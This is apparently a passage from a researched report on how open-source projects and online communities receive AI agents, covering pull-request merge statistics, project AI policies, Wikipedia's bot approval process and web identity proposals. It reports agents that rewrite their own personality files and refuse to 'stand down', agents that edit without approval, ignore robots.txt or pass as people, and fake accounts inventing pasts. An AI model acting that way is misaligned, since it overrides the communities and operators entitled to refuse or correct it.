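The operator's statement is little help. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which contradicts the rest of the account and is presumably missing a "not". Nobody can check the account, because the operator is anonymous and has not released a full message log.

The personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to "stand down" if it was right, to push back against people who tried to intimidate it, and not to be an "asshole". None of this orders an attack on anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. But OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, lets an agent rewrite its own personality file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down had appeared. The agent may have added it after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or the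 operator may have written it and forgotten. Dated versions of the file would settle this, but the operator has published only one version.

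## Which AI contributions software projects accept

Open-source software projects let anyone read their code and propose changes, and their public logs provide a much larger sample of how people treat AI agents' work. By late October 2025, researchers had collected 2.7 million of these proposed changes, called pull requests, from coding agents. Popular projects merged most of the ones they received, although the person who merged an agent's work was often the person who ran the agent.

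### How a project reviews a pull request

A contributor edits a copy of the project's code and opens a pull request, which shows every changed line and includes the reason for the change. The project's automatic checks usually run first. Reviewers then comment, the contributor revises the change, and someone with permission to alter the project merges or closes the request.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that an AI agent called Devin proposed for a slow function in the scheduling software Cal.com. Devin reported that the fix cut the running time from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Its request included a speed test, and three minutes later a maintainer suggested a stricter one. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it about an hour after Devin submitted it, although nobody reported checking the claimed speed-up.

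Most research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset that covers Devin, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor, among others. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used its records of each request's text, outcome, changed files, comments and project. Researchers usually keep only projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users award as a kind of bookmark. That leaves 71,677 of the 2.7 million requests, so the findings may not hold for small projects. The findings also describe agents that are more than a year old, and their makers have since released much better ones.

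AIDev doesn't show whether an agent acted alone or a developer told it to open the pull request, so many of the requests may have come from developers using a tool rather than from unsupervised agents.

### Who merges agents' work

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects had merged 71.5 per cent of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents and closed 21.6 per cent without merging them, while the rest were still open. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) left out open pull requests and compared the agents with people.

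| Author of the request | Requests decided | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% |
| People | 6,149 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% |
| Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% |

Codex did slightly better than people, but the comparison is misleading because someone who uses Codex, Cursor or Claude Code normally opens the request from their own account and may have permission to merge it. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 fixes that agents had written to make software faster. Among the fixes that were merged, the person running the agent did the merging for 81 per cent of Codex's, 84 per cent of Claude Code's and 95 per cent of Cursor's. Of the 306 fixes that people merged for their own agents, 209 were merged within an hour, nearly always without a written comment from anyone.

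Codex's high acceptance rate therefore partly measures how satisfied people are with an agent they chose, as a survey of a delivery robot's customers would. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, so someone else has to merge their work. Their lower rates come closer to measuring how a community judges an outsider, although the person who set the agent to work may belong to the project.

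Qi and colleagues also compared 1,059 agent requests, almost all of them Devin's, with 953 from people in the same five projects. The projects merged 41 per cent of the agents' requests and 80 per cent of the people's. Much of this gap came from people merging their own work without anyone's approval, which the agents could not do. Someone other than the author merged similar shares, 39 per cent of the agents' requests and 35 per cent of the people's. Reviewers approved the agents' work less often, 35 per cent of the time against 53 per cent for people's work. The projects merged about 95 per cent of approved requests from both groups.

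A case at crewAI, one of the five projects, resembles the experiments psychologists use to test for a double standard. Devin proposed deleting two lines of code that duplicated some text. The only response was an automated review posted from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the request eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. The two changes were identical, so code quality can't explain the difference. But the reviewer may have known the developer well, and an unknown human might have waited as long as Devin did.

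### Why projects turn agents down

A project can reject a pull request for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected requests from projects with at least 500 stars. In 35.7 per cent, they found clear signs that the agent had failed, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2 per cent were rejected for workflow reasons, for example because someone else had already made the change or the request was only a trial. They found no reason for the remaining 33.1 per cent. The agent's failures could therefore account for anything from 36 to 69 per cent of the rejections, depending on why maintainers closed the unexplained ones.

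Reviewers often reject pull requests without explanation, whether they come from AI agents or people. Nakashima and colleagues read 109 rejected requests from each of five agents and 109 from people. Reviewers had given no explanation for 69 per cent of the agents' requests and 62 per cent of the people's. They gave a reason that amounted to distrust of AI-written code for only one of the 545 agent requests, though some of the unexplained rejections may have had the same cause.

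Devin itself closed about a third of its rejected requests in that sample because they had gone a week without a response. Nobody in the project had to refuse these requests, but a maintainer who ignores one for a week may still be refusing it.

Large changes are harder to review. Nachuma and Zibran found that they were less likely to be merged, even after allowing for which agent wrote them. Nakashima and colleagues found eight pull requests from agents that reviewers or authors had abandoned as too large, and none from people. This difference is weak evidence, because even if people sent oversized requests at the same rate as agents, a sample of 109 human requests would contain fewer than two.

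Failing tests, duplicated work and reviewers losing interest are also common reasons for rejection, according to research by Ehsani and colleagues summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026). After controlling for other factors, Nachuma and Zibran found that requests that added tests were no more likely to be accepted. Requests with force pushes, which overwrite the history of a change, were less likely to be accepted. A reviewer who returns after a force push may have trouble seeing what is new.

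In that analysis, success correlated most strongly with whether anyone had reviewed the request. Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 requests closely. In all 30 that were merged, reviewers had asked for something specific and the agent's revisions had provided it. Of the 30 that failed, ten involved disagreements over design, seven were incomplete, and only two failed mainly because of errors or failing checks.

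However, getting a reviewer's attention may not itself improve an agent's chances. Reviewers may choose requests that already look promising, and an approval counts as a review. Qi and colleagues found reviews or comments from other people on 40 per cent of merged performance fixes and 38 per cent of rejected ones, but approvals on 28 per cent of merged fixes and only 1 per cent of rejected ones. Requests can also be merged without any exchange, as Peralta and colleagues found in 79 per cent of the 364 merged requests they read.

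Reviewers also have to explain the project to newcomers, and agents don't seem to need much more explanation than people do. Farrag analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' requests, using data up to September 2026. About 6.5 per cent mentioned existing code outside the change, often to point the contributor to something the project already had. The rate was similar for comments on people's requests.

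### What a project's past decisions predict

Whether a request will be accepted is largely predictable before anyone has reviewed it. Pansuriya and colleagues trained models on information available when a request opens, and predicted acceptance with an F1 score above 0.95. This score combines the share of predicted merges that were correct with the share of actual merges the model found, and its maximum is 1. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always predicts a merge would score 0.87 if projects merge 77 per cent of requests, as they did for the five agents in the table above.

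In their study of performance fixes, Qi and colleagues found that a project's record with other agent requests was a more informative predictor. For each fix, they calculated the share of those requests already decided that the project had merged. Where that share was 40 per cent or less, projects accepted 33 per cent of the new fixes. Where it was over 90 per cent, they accepted 84 per cent.

They then used logistic regression to hold other things constant, including the agent, the size of the change and the project's popularity. The odds of acceptance were 13.7 times as high in a project that had merged all earlier requests from agents as in one that had merged none. Odds are the probability that a request is accepted divided by the probability that it isn't, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1.

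Few projects are at those extremes, so a smaller difference makes a more useful example. Suppose one project has merged 40 per cent of agents' earlier requests and another 80 per cent, a difference of 0.4. The odds of a merge would be 13.7 to the power 0.4, or about 2.85, times as high in the second project. A fix with a 50 per cent chance in the first project would have a 74 per cent chance in the second (2.85 ÷ 3.85). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio of 13.7 is 6.3 to 30, which puts that chance between 68 and 80 per cent. A weaker fix with a 20 per cent chance in the first project would have about a 42 per cent chance in the second.

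By comparison, most of what the researchers recorded about the fixes themselves made no detectable difference to whether they were merged, including the kind of problem, the tests and any measurement of the speed-up. The exception was deleted lines, which made up 26 per cent of the changes in merged fixes and 15 per cent in rejected ones. This difference was clear in projects that had merged between 40 and 91 per cent of agents' earlier requests. The researchers couldn't detect it in projects that had merged a smaller share, but they had only 165 fixes from those projects. What an agent does may therefore matter most in projects that are already willing to consider its work.

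The study's categories also missed differences between fixes that a careful reader could see. The researchers gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and hid the outcomes. The model judged the merged fix better in 33 pairs, often because the rejected one added code that the problem didn't require. The model may have seen some of these public pull requests during training, but the result is still a reason not to conclude that quality hardly matters.

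### Trust or the kind of project

Projects accepted 37 per cent of performance fixes from an agent they had never dealt with, 51 per cent after merging one to four of its requests, and 70 per cent after merging 20 or more. These figures seem to support one possible reading of the earlier merge rate, as a measure of the trust an agent earns by doing good work.

However, the same pattern would appear even if maintainers never changed their minds. A project that always accepts nine in ten pull requests from agents soon reaches 20 merges, while one that accepts one in ten may never do so. Projects that have merged many agent contributions are therefore mostly lenient ones, and probably were from the start. A project that bans agents will also have a low merge rate, whatever its maintainers think of a particular agent.

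Acceptance also varied with the kind of software. Projects accepted 68 per cent of the fixes to code libraries but only 40 per cent of those to build tools, which turn source code into working programs. Qi and colleagues found similar differences when they looked at Codex and Copilot separately. For agents that run under a person's own account, the earlier merge rate may reflect only how readily that person merges the agent's work. The researchers say their figures measure history rather than trust.

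Maintainers who rely on an agent's record may be relying on work that nobody checked. When the researchers ran 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen also changed the software's behaviour in ways the request hadn't mentioned. The researchers chose fixes that were easy to test, so these shares may not apply to all merged fixes. Maintainers also asked for a measurement in only 3 per cent of rejections.

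Following individual projects from their first agent request would help separate trust from leniency. If a project's maintainers learn to trust an agent, they should accept more of its changes after several have worked well, and fewer after one has caused trouble. In a bolder test, which would need the maintainers' agreement in advance, researchers could send a project equally good changes and randomly vary whether the account belonged to a familiar agent or a new one.

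### What written policies allow

Many projects have begun to write down their rules on AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched 2,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245. They added policies from 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281.

| What the policy does | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
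| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose their use of AI | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

The 83.3 per cent figure covers only projects with a policy, and the researchers found no policy for about seven in eight of the popular projects. It also overstates acceptance of AI agents. Most policies require a person to understand, review or test the change, so a project that permits AI can still exclude agents that submit work without anyone's approval.

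Projects are stricter about conversation than about code. Of the policies, 27.8 per cent forbid AI-written comments and discussion, and 13.9 per cent permit them. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) found that several projects, including NumPy and SciPy, accept disclosed AI code but not AI-written bug reports. Maintainers can test code, but they can't tell that a reported bug doesn't exist until someone has spent time trying to reproduce it.

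Projects' rules also conflict. Apache Kafka, a data-processing project, asks contributors who used AI to add a tag such as "Co-Authored-By" to their changes, while Requests, a Python library, tells them to remove any tag that credits an AI as co-author. An agent that follows one project's rules may break another's, so its operator needs to check the rules for each project.

Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against "AI slop", meaning low-quality work that people produce in bulk with AI. The most common, with 91 instances, was closing these submissions with little or no review. Another 39 let maintainers ban or block the sender, and 26 prohibited fully autonomous agents. Rarer measures include a limit of three open submissions per person and a rule that contributors must get approval before they start. Ghostty, a terminal program, publishes a list of people who have sent bad AI work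 so that other projects can avoid them too. The AI project llama.cpp instructs autonomous agents to remove it from their list of targets.

Such instructions work only if the agent reads and follows them, and a ban on unsupervised agents is hard to enforce against one that passes for a person. Still, an operator can read a project's written policy before deploying an agent and learn whether the project consents, and on what terms. Residents of a town rarely give deployers that information before a machine arrives.

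These policies are too new to explain most of the decisions in AIDev. Of the 92 separate policy files the researchers tracked, 84 date from 2026, after the dataset ends, and about half of the 92 had already been revised. The share of permissive policies rose from 78 per cent in the researchers' earlier survey of 118 policies to 83.3 per cent in the later one, so there is no sign of a general move towards bans. However, the later survey covered more projects, which may explain the increase.

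### Which bans a better model could end

Robles and German examined the reasons for bans in 42 projects, most of which gave more than one reason. Their sample combined popular projects with a volunteer-compiled list that included many projects that reject AI, so it shows the range of reasons better than how common each one is.

| Reason for the ban | Projects | Could a better model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
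| Burden on maintainers | 34 | Partly, but someone still has to review good work |
| Code quality | 33 | Yes, if maintainers can verify the improvement |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | Not through better code; it depends on the law and the training data |
| Contributors must certify their right to submit the code | 15 | No, unless the legal position becomes clearer |
| Trust and dialogue between people | 15 | No |
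| Learning by newcomers | 14 | No |
| Ethics | 8 | Not through better code alone |
| Security | 3 | Yes, if it introduces fewer vulnerabilities |

The researchers judged quality to be the main motive for the ban in 18 projects, legal uncertainty in 16 and ethics in eight. At most 18 of the 42 bans, or 43 per cent, would lose their main reason if agents wrote reliably good code. Even some of those might survive, because better agents could send more requests than volunteers have time to read, and the complaint is about that burden as well as the quality of the code.

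The legal objection is that a model may reproduce code from its training data whose licence the project can't accept. Clear court rulings might resolve this, as might a model trained only on code its makers had permission to use, but greater capability alone would not. The ethical objections concern the use of people's work without consent, low pay for workers who label data, and AI's consumption of energy and water. A company could address some of these by building its models differently, but that may not satisfy a project that objects to the AI industry as a whole.

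Maintainers of Zig, a programming language, ban AI partly because reviewing AI-written work doesn't train a future contributor. Better AI code could even strengthen this objection. At least six projects in the sample, including the compiler project LLVM, reserve easy tasks for newcomers to learn from, as matplotlib had done with the task its unwelcome agent took. The maintainer of XScreenSaver, a collection of screen savers, made a related objection: "If you didn't bother writing it, I'm not going to bother reading it."

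Some projects have already reversed their bans. The maintainers of NetBox, a tool for managing computer networks, replaced their ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for coding agents. If quality was the main obstacle for the 18 projects that put it first, more of them are likely to lift their bans as agents improve, while most of the 24 with legal or ethical motives are likely to keep theirs.

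## What this means for deploying AI agents

Communities won't all admit an AI agent just because its work improves, since fewer than half of the bans that Robles and German examined rest mainly on the quality of AI-written code. A deployer also has to decide how to introduce the agent, how much it should do and when to withdraw it, and the community can check each of these decisions by asking a question.

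| What the deployer should do | What the community can ask | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Identify whose space it is | Who will check and undo the agent's work? | Cases only |
| Find the written and unwritten rules | Which of our past decisions has the operator read? | Correlational |
| Ask before the first act | Can we still say no? | Experimental for noise, correlational for wind farms, cases only for agents |
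| Name the agent as a machine and give a reachable operator | Does a person answer when we write? | Experimental but mixed for the label, cases only for the operator |
| Limit volume | Who sets the limit? | Correlational for the size of a change, cases only for the number |
| Accept refusal without escalating | What did the agent do the last time someone refused it? | Cases only |
| Repair harm | Whose time will the repair take? | Experimental for apologies, cases only for clean-up |
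| Set in advance what would end the deployment | What happens if nobody renews it? | Cases only |

Some of the evidence for these choices is correlational. Researchers compared people or projects that already differed, so something else may explain the results. None of the experiments supporting them took place in an online volunteer community.

### Before the agent acts

The owner of a website is often not the person who has to deal with an agent's work. GitHub hosts matplotlib's code, for example, but volunteers review the changes. An operator who has accepted GitHub's terms has therefore not asked the volunteers whose time the agent will take up.

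Written rules are easy to find where they exist. To find unwritten ones, an operator could copy the method in *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026), a study of five Reddit forums for people recovering from opioid addiction. The team collected the forums' 42 written rules, then took ten posts from each forum and compared the replies that members had scored highest and lowest. Two readers separately noted what seemed to distinguish the replies, and the team also searched earlier research for norms that votes might not reveal. An operator could compare a software project's accepted and rejected pull requests in the same way. A project's past decisions predict its later ones, but nobody has shown that an agent does better because its operator studied them.

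Asking the community first has somewhat better support. In a laboratory, people whom researchers had consulted found the same aircraft noise less annoying, and wind-farm neighbours who thought the planning was fair were much more positive about the turbines. The request has to come before the agent first acts, because a community that learns of the agent afterwards can only decide how to respond.

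Labelling the agent as AI may make people trust it somewhat less, but they can't consent to an agent they don't know is there. Operators may have to add the label themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and for 21 of them found no documentation that they identify themselves as AI by default.

### After a refusal or a mistake

An operator can instruct an agent to stop when someone refuses it and to pass any objection to a person, who may still appeal through the community's own channels. Gizmodo reported that the operator of the agent that Wikipedia blocked called the ban an "overreaction" and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. He was entitled to disagree with the editors, but he could have done so himself under his own name.

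Apologies don't fully restore trust in a robot after repeated mistakes. Besides apologising, an agent's operator can often revert edits, close unfinished requests and warn anyone who relied on the faulty work.

The conditions for ending a deployment should be specific enough that nobody has to argue about whether the agent has met them. An operator might promise to stop the agent if more than one in 20 of its changes needs reverting, or if a maintainer's message goes unanswered for two days. What happens if nobody acts also matters, because it affects which side has to campaign. Chicago's robot pilot ends in 2027 unless the council votes to continue it, so the companies have to win support, whereas opponents have to organise against a deployment that continues until someone stops it.

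### How Wikipedia approves bots

Wikipedia's editors have long had a procedure for admitting automated accounts, or bots. A volunteer committee, the Bot Approvals Group, has run it since March 2006, according to The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008). The steps are in Wikipedia's bot policy.

1. The operator, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, files a public request. It states exactly what the bot will do and links to discussions in which editors agreed that they wanted the task done. The bot needs its own account, with a name that shows it is automated and a page that identifies the operator.
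2. Editors and members of the group comment and ask questions. The policy encourages operators to notify the people whose pages the bot would affect, because agreements among a few editors on a quiet page have often caused controversy later.
3. A member of the group usually allows a short trial and sets its limits. The operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes, and the group can extend the trial if problems appear.
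4. The group approves or declines the request. Approval covers only the task described, and a completely new task usually needs a new request.
5. Editors can ask the group to re-examine an approved bot, and the group can add conditions or withdraw approval. Many bots have a stop button. Administrators can block a bot that goes beyond its approval, and approval lapses if the bot and its operator are both inactive for two years.

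The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence. Someone who drives well without a licence still breaks the law, and a licence doesn't entitle anyone to speed. On this view, the agent Tom still needed approval even though its articles cited verifiable sources.

The procedure takes a lot of volunteer time because members have to read requests and watch trials. In 2008 only 14 of the group's 28 members were active. Some requests become outdated while waiting. The experience requirement also excludes newcomers, however good their software is.

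Wikipedia designed its bot approval procedure for programs that do repetitive jobs quickly. The usual limit is 20 edits a minute, but The Wikipedian notes that an AI agent can work at a human pace. The policy also generally forbids unsupervised bots to make changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because no programmer can foresee every exception. An agent that writes articles would therefore have little chance of approval. Editors made approval even less likely in March 2026 by adopting a guideline against AI-generated text in new or existing articles, although people may use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing (Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

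A community might accept an agent for a narrower task. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. Editors would then decide what to write.

An approval procedure can't stop an operator who ignores it. Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*) reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia without approval. The foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, complained that others had to clean up after AI agents. Wikipedia's approval procedure has lasted two decades, which suggests it works for operators who accept its authority, but nobody seems to have measured how much trouble it prevents.

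### What a checklist for robots offers software

The checklist for public robots by Liang and colleagues covers the robot, the people who encounter it and the public site. It treats the research team and the robot as guests in other people's space. Before a deployment, the team gets approval from whoever runs the site and informs the public. During the deployment, the team stays in touch with people who work there, such as janitors and security guards. Passers-by need a way to contact the team, for example, to have their data removed, and a handler needs to be ready to explain what the robot is doing. Afterwards, the team cleans up and reports its results.

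Most of these practices have an equivalent for software. Robot researchers visit a site at the time of day they plan to use it, and an agent's operator can read a project's current queue to see how busy the reviewers are. Operators can first test the agent on a private copy of the project. They can assign someone to watch it while it runs, and they can close its unfinished requests when they withdraw it.

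People can often find a robot's handler nearby, but an AI agent's operator is out of sight, so the agent's account and messages have to show how to reach a person. The checklist is mainly a guide to making a deployment succeed, so an operator should also add an entry for what to do if the community rejects the deployment.

The checklist is based on its authors' experience and interviews with six experts. One author used it to prepare a deployment in a university rotunda and found that it helped her team anticipate the building managers' concerns. But more people came than she expected, and the robot moved so much that a motor overheated. Nobody has compared deployments that used the checklist with those that didn't.

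### How much work an agent may submit

Suppose three volunteers each spend two hours a week reviewing submissions to a project, and each review takes 15 minutes. Together they can review 24 submissions a week. If people submit 20, an agent can add four without making anyone wait.

That limit can easily shrink. If each of the agent's items needs a second review after revision, it takes 30 minutes, and the volunteers have time for only two. In a week when people submit 23 items, the volunteers have time for only one from the agent. If the agent sends ten items every week, the backlog grows by six a week. After ten weeks it reaches 60 items, which would take the volunteers two and a half weeks to clear even if nothing new arrived.

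The project has to limit the total number of items and decide who waits, because only it can see the whole queue. A limit for each operator isn't enough. If the volunteers have room for four items and ten operators each send four, the volunteers receive 40. They may also prefer to leave that room unused and finish early.

### Where the comparison with robots fails

The number of delivery robots in a city is limited by pavement space and by the work of building each one, charging it and rescuing it from the snow. But an operator can start another copy of an agent for little more than the cost of running it, and the agent can keep opening requests after reviewers have run out of time.

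Robots are also easier to trace than AI agents. A pedestrian can photograph a robot and complain to the council, but a website's operator may see only what looks like another visitor. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, seven had stable, published names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its agents' activity on a small German wiki only after Reuters had revealed it.

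One operator's agents can enter many communities at once, whereas a robot is on one street at a time, under one council. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents also turned up on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Each community sees only its own share of the activity and may consider it too small to pursue.

Even asking permission becomes a burden at this scale. If an agent asks 1,000 projects for permission and each maintainer spends five minutes replying, the replies take about 83 hours of other people's time. An operator should therefore read published policies first and write only to projects where there is a particular reason to contribute.

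Agents are less threatening than robots in one respect. Some of their mistakes can be undone, while an injury caused by a robot on the pavement can't. For example, an editor can reverse an agent's bad change to an article in seconds and check the log to see what happened.

### Proposals for identity and permission on the web

Since 1994, websites have been able to publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers may read, but compliance is voluntary. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that AI companies use to fetch pages when a user asks a question. Anthropic's tool read robots.txt, but the tests recorded no request for the file from OpenAI's or xAI's tools. None of the three waited when a server returned a message to try again later. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply because a person started the request.

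Firmer instructions may not help. Research by Liu and colleagues, summarised in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), found that crawlers obeyed stricter directives less.

Robots.txt also can't describe what an agent may do on a page. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file that could. A site might use it to limit agents to ten posts an hour, require "bot" in their usernames, and forbid them to send users direct messages. The researchers accept that some agents would ignore the file, but think sites could then concentrate on blocking those rather than every agent.

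*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file with separate rules for personal assistants and for crawlers that gather training data. It says servers would apply the rules according to the purpose each agent declares, so this would not be an honour system. But an agent that declares a false purpose would get the wrong rules unless the site could check. Another proposal, *terms.txt* (2026), would add compensation for the site.

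Other proposals deal with identity. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a draft standard under which an agent signs each request with a secret key and gives a web address where its provider publishes the matching public key. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and can then recognise the same agent next time and limit or block it. But the draft states that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission. An agent can also abandon one address and set up another. A companion IETF draft would let agents publish their purpose and how often they expect to send requests.

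Communities have begun to discuss their own labels. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records support for requiring a machine-readable tag on bots that send AI-written messages on that chat network. Attendees also worried about adopting bot rules they couldn't enforce. Norman (2026), in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, similarly argues that written policies help only people who are willing to read them, and that most AI pull requests to the mapping project OpenStreetMap pass the automatic checks.

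These proposals would mostly help honest operators, which is still useful because many operators may break rules out of ignorance. A site could also admit signed agents and restrict unsigned ones, which would give operators a reason to identify themselves. But sites might then treat a signature as permission, or shut out hobbyists who haven't set up signing.

### Who speaks for a community

Moderators and maintainers have the strongest claim to speak for an online community because they do the work, deal with the consequences and know its history. But they are few and often unelected. Most people who rely on matplotlib or read Wikipedia never take part in those projects' discussions, and they might welcome an agent that fixed errors faster. In a recovery forum, the people with the most at stake may be too unwell to join a debate about rules.

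A deployer has no better claim than the moderators to speak for silent members, and so shouldn't ignore the moderators on those members' behalf. It makes more sense to require broader agreement to accept an agent than to refuse one. A maintainer can refuse to review an agent's work because the time is hers, but she can't consent for the other maintainers, or for forum members whose posts the agent would read. Members who disagree with a refusal can try to change the policy, and in open-source software they can copy the code and start a project that welcomes agents.

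### When outsiders would benefit

A community's refusal can harm people outside it. If robotaxis prevent injuries, a city that bans them leaves some visitors worse off as well as its residents. If an agent finds a serious security flaw in a software library that millions of people use, and the maintainers don't accept AI-written reports, their right to choose what they read seems to matter little compared with the risk to everyone else.

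The opposing argument is that almost every deployer believes outsiders will benefit. The Zurich researchers defended their secret experiment on Reddit by citing the importance of its subject. If a deployer's own estimate of the benefit were enough, deployers could override almost any refusal.

Whether an override is justified therefore depends largely on who decides. A legislature can weigh the interests of people outside a city and answer to voters for the result, although companies lobby it too. An agent's operator has no such authority. For the security flaw, the operator could check the report personally and send it to the maintainers, or take it to an organisation that coordinates such disclosures. Either would protect the library's users without forcing an agent on the project. An override is easiest to defend when the harm is serious, no gentler method would work, and someone other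 than the deployer decides.

Agents that act for disabled users are a harder case. Marro and colleagues argue that sites which block all agents also shut out accessibility tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records a broader argument from the AI company Perplexity, that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" and so a site's rules for crawlers shouldn't apply to them. A blind person who sends an agent to buy train tickets is a customer of the site, and a refusal affects her directly. Her need is a good reason to let the agent do what she could otherwise do herself, but it doesn't justify disguising the agent. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity over an agent that didn't identify itself.

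### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Operators who ask a community for permission to deploy an agent will try to persuade it. They can reasonably do this by explaining what the agent does, showing trial results and changing the design in response to objections. If they did none of this, the community would have to decide without knowing what the agent does or how well it works.

Knowing a community's norms can help an operator see where an agent doesn't belong, but it can also help the operator get round members' judgement by passing the agent off as one of them. Mittal and colleagues found that replies by GPT-4, an old model, followed many of the recovery forums' norms, and about 60 per cent offered reassurance. But members value advice from people who have been through addiction themselves. An agent could follow that norm only by inventing a past, as the fake accounts on r/changemyview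 did.

One way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether a tactic would still work if people knew why the deployer was using it. Limiting an agent to four requests a week would work just as well if the maintainers knew the reason. A friendly personality designed to make refusal feel rude might stop working if they knew. Gifts are harder to judge because people know about them and may still feel obliged. A deployer who wants to help a community could donate whether or not the community accepts the agent.
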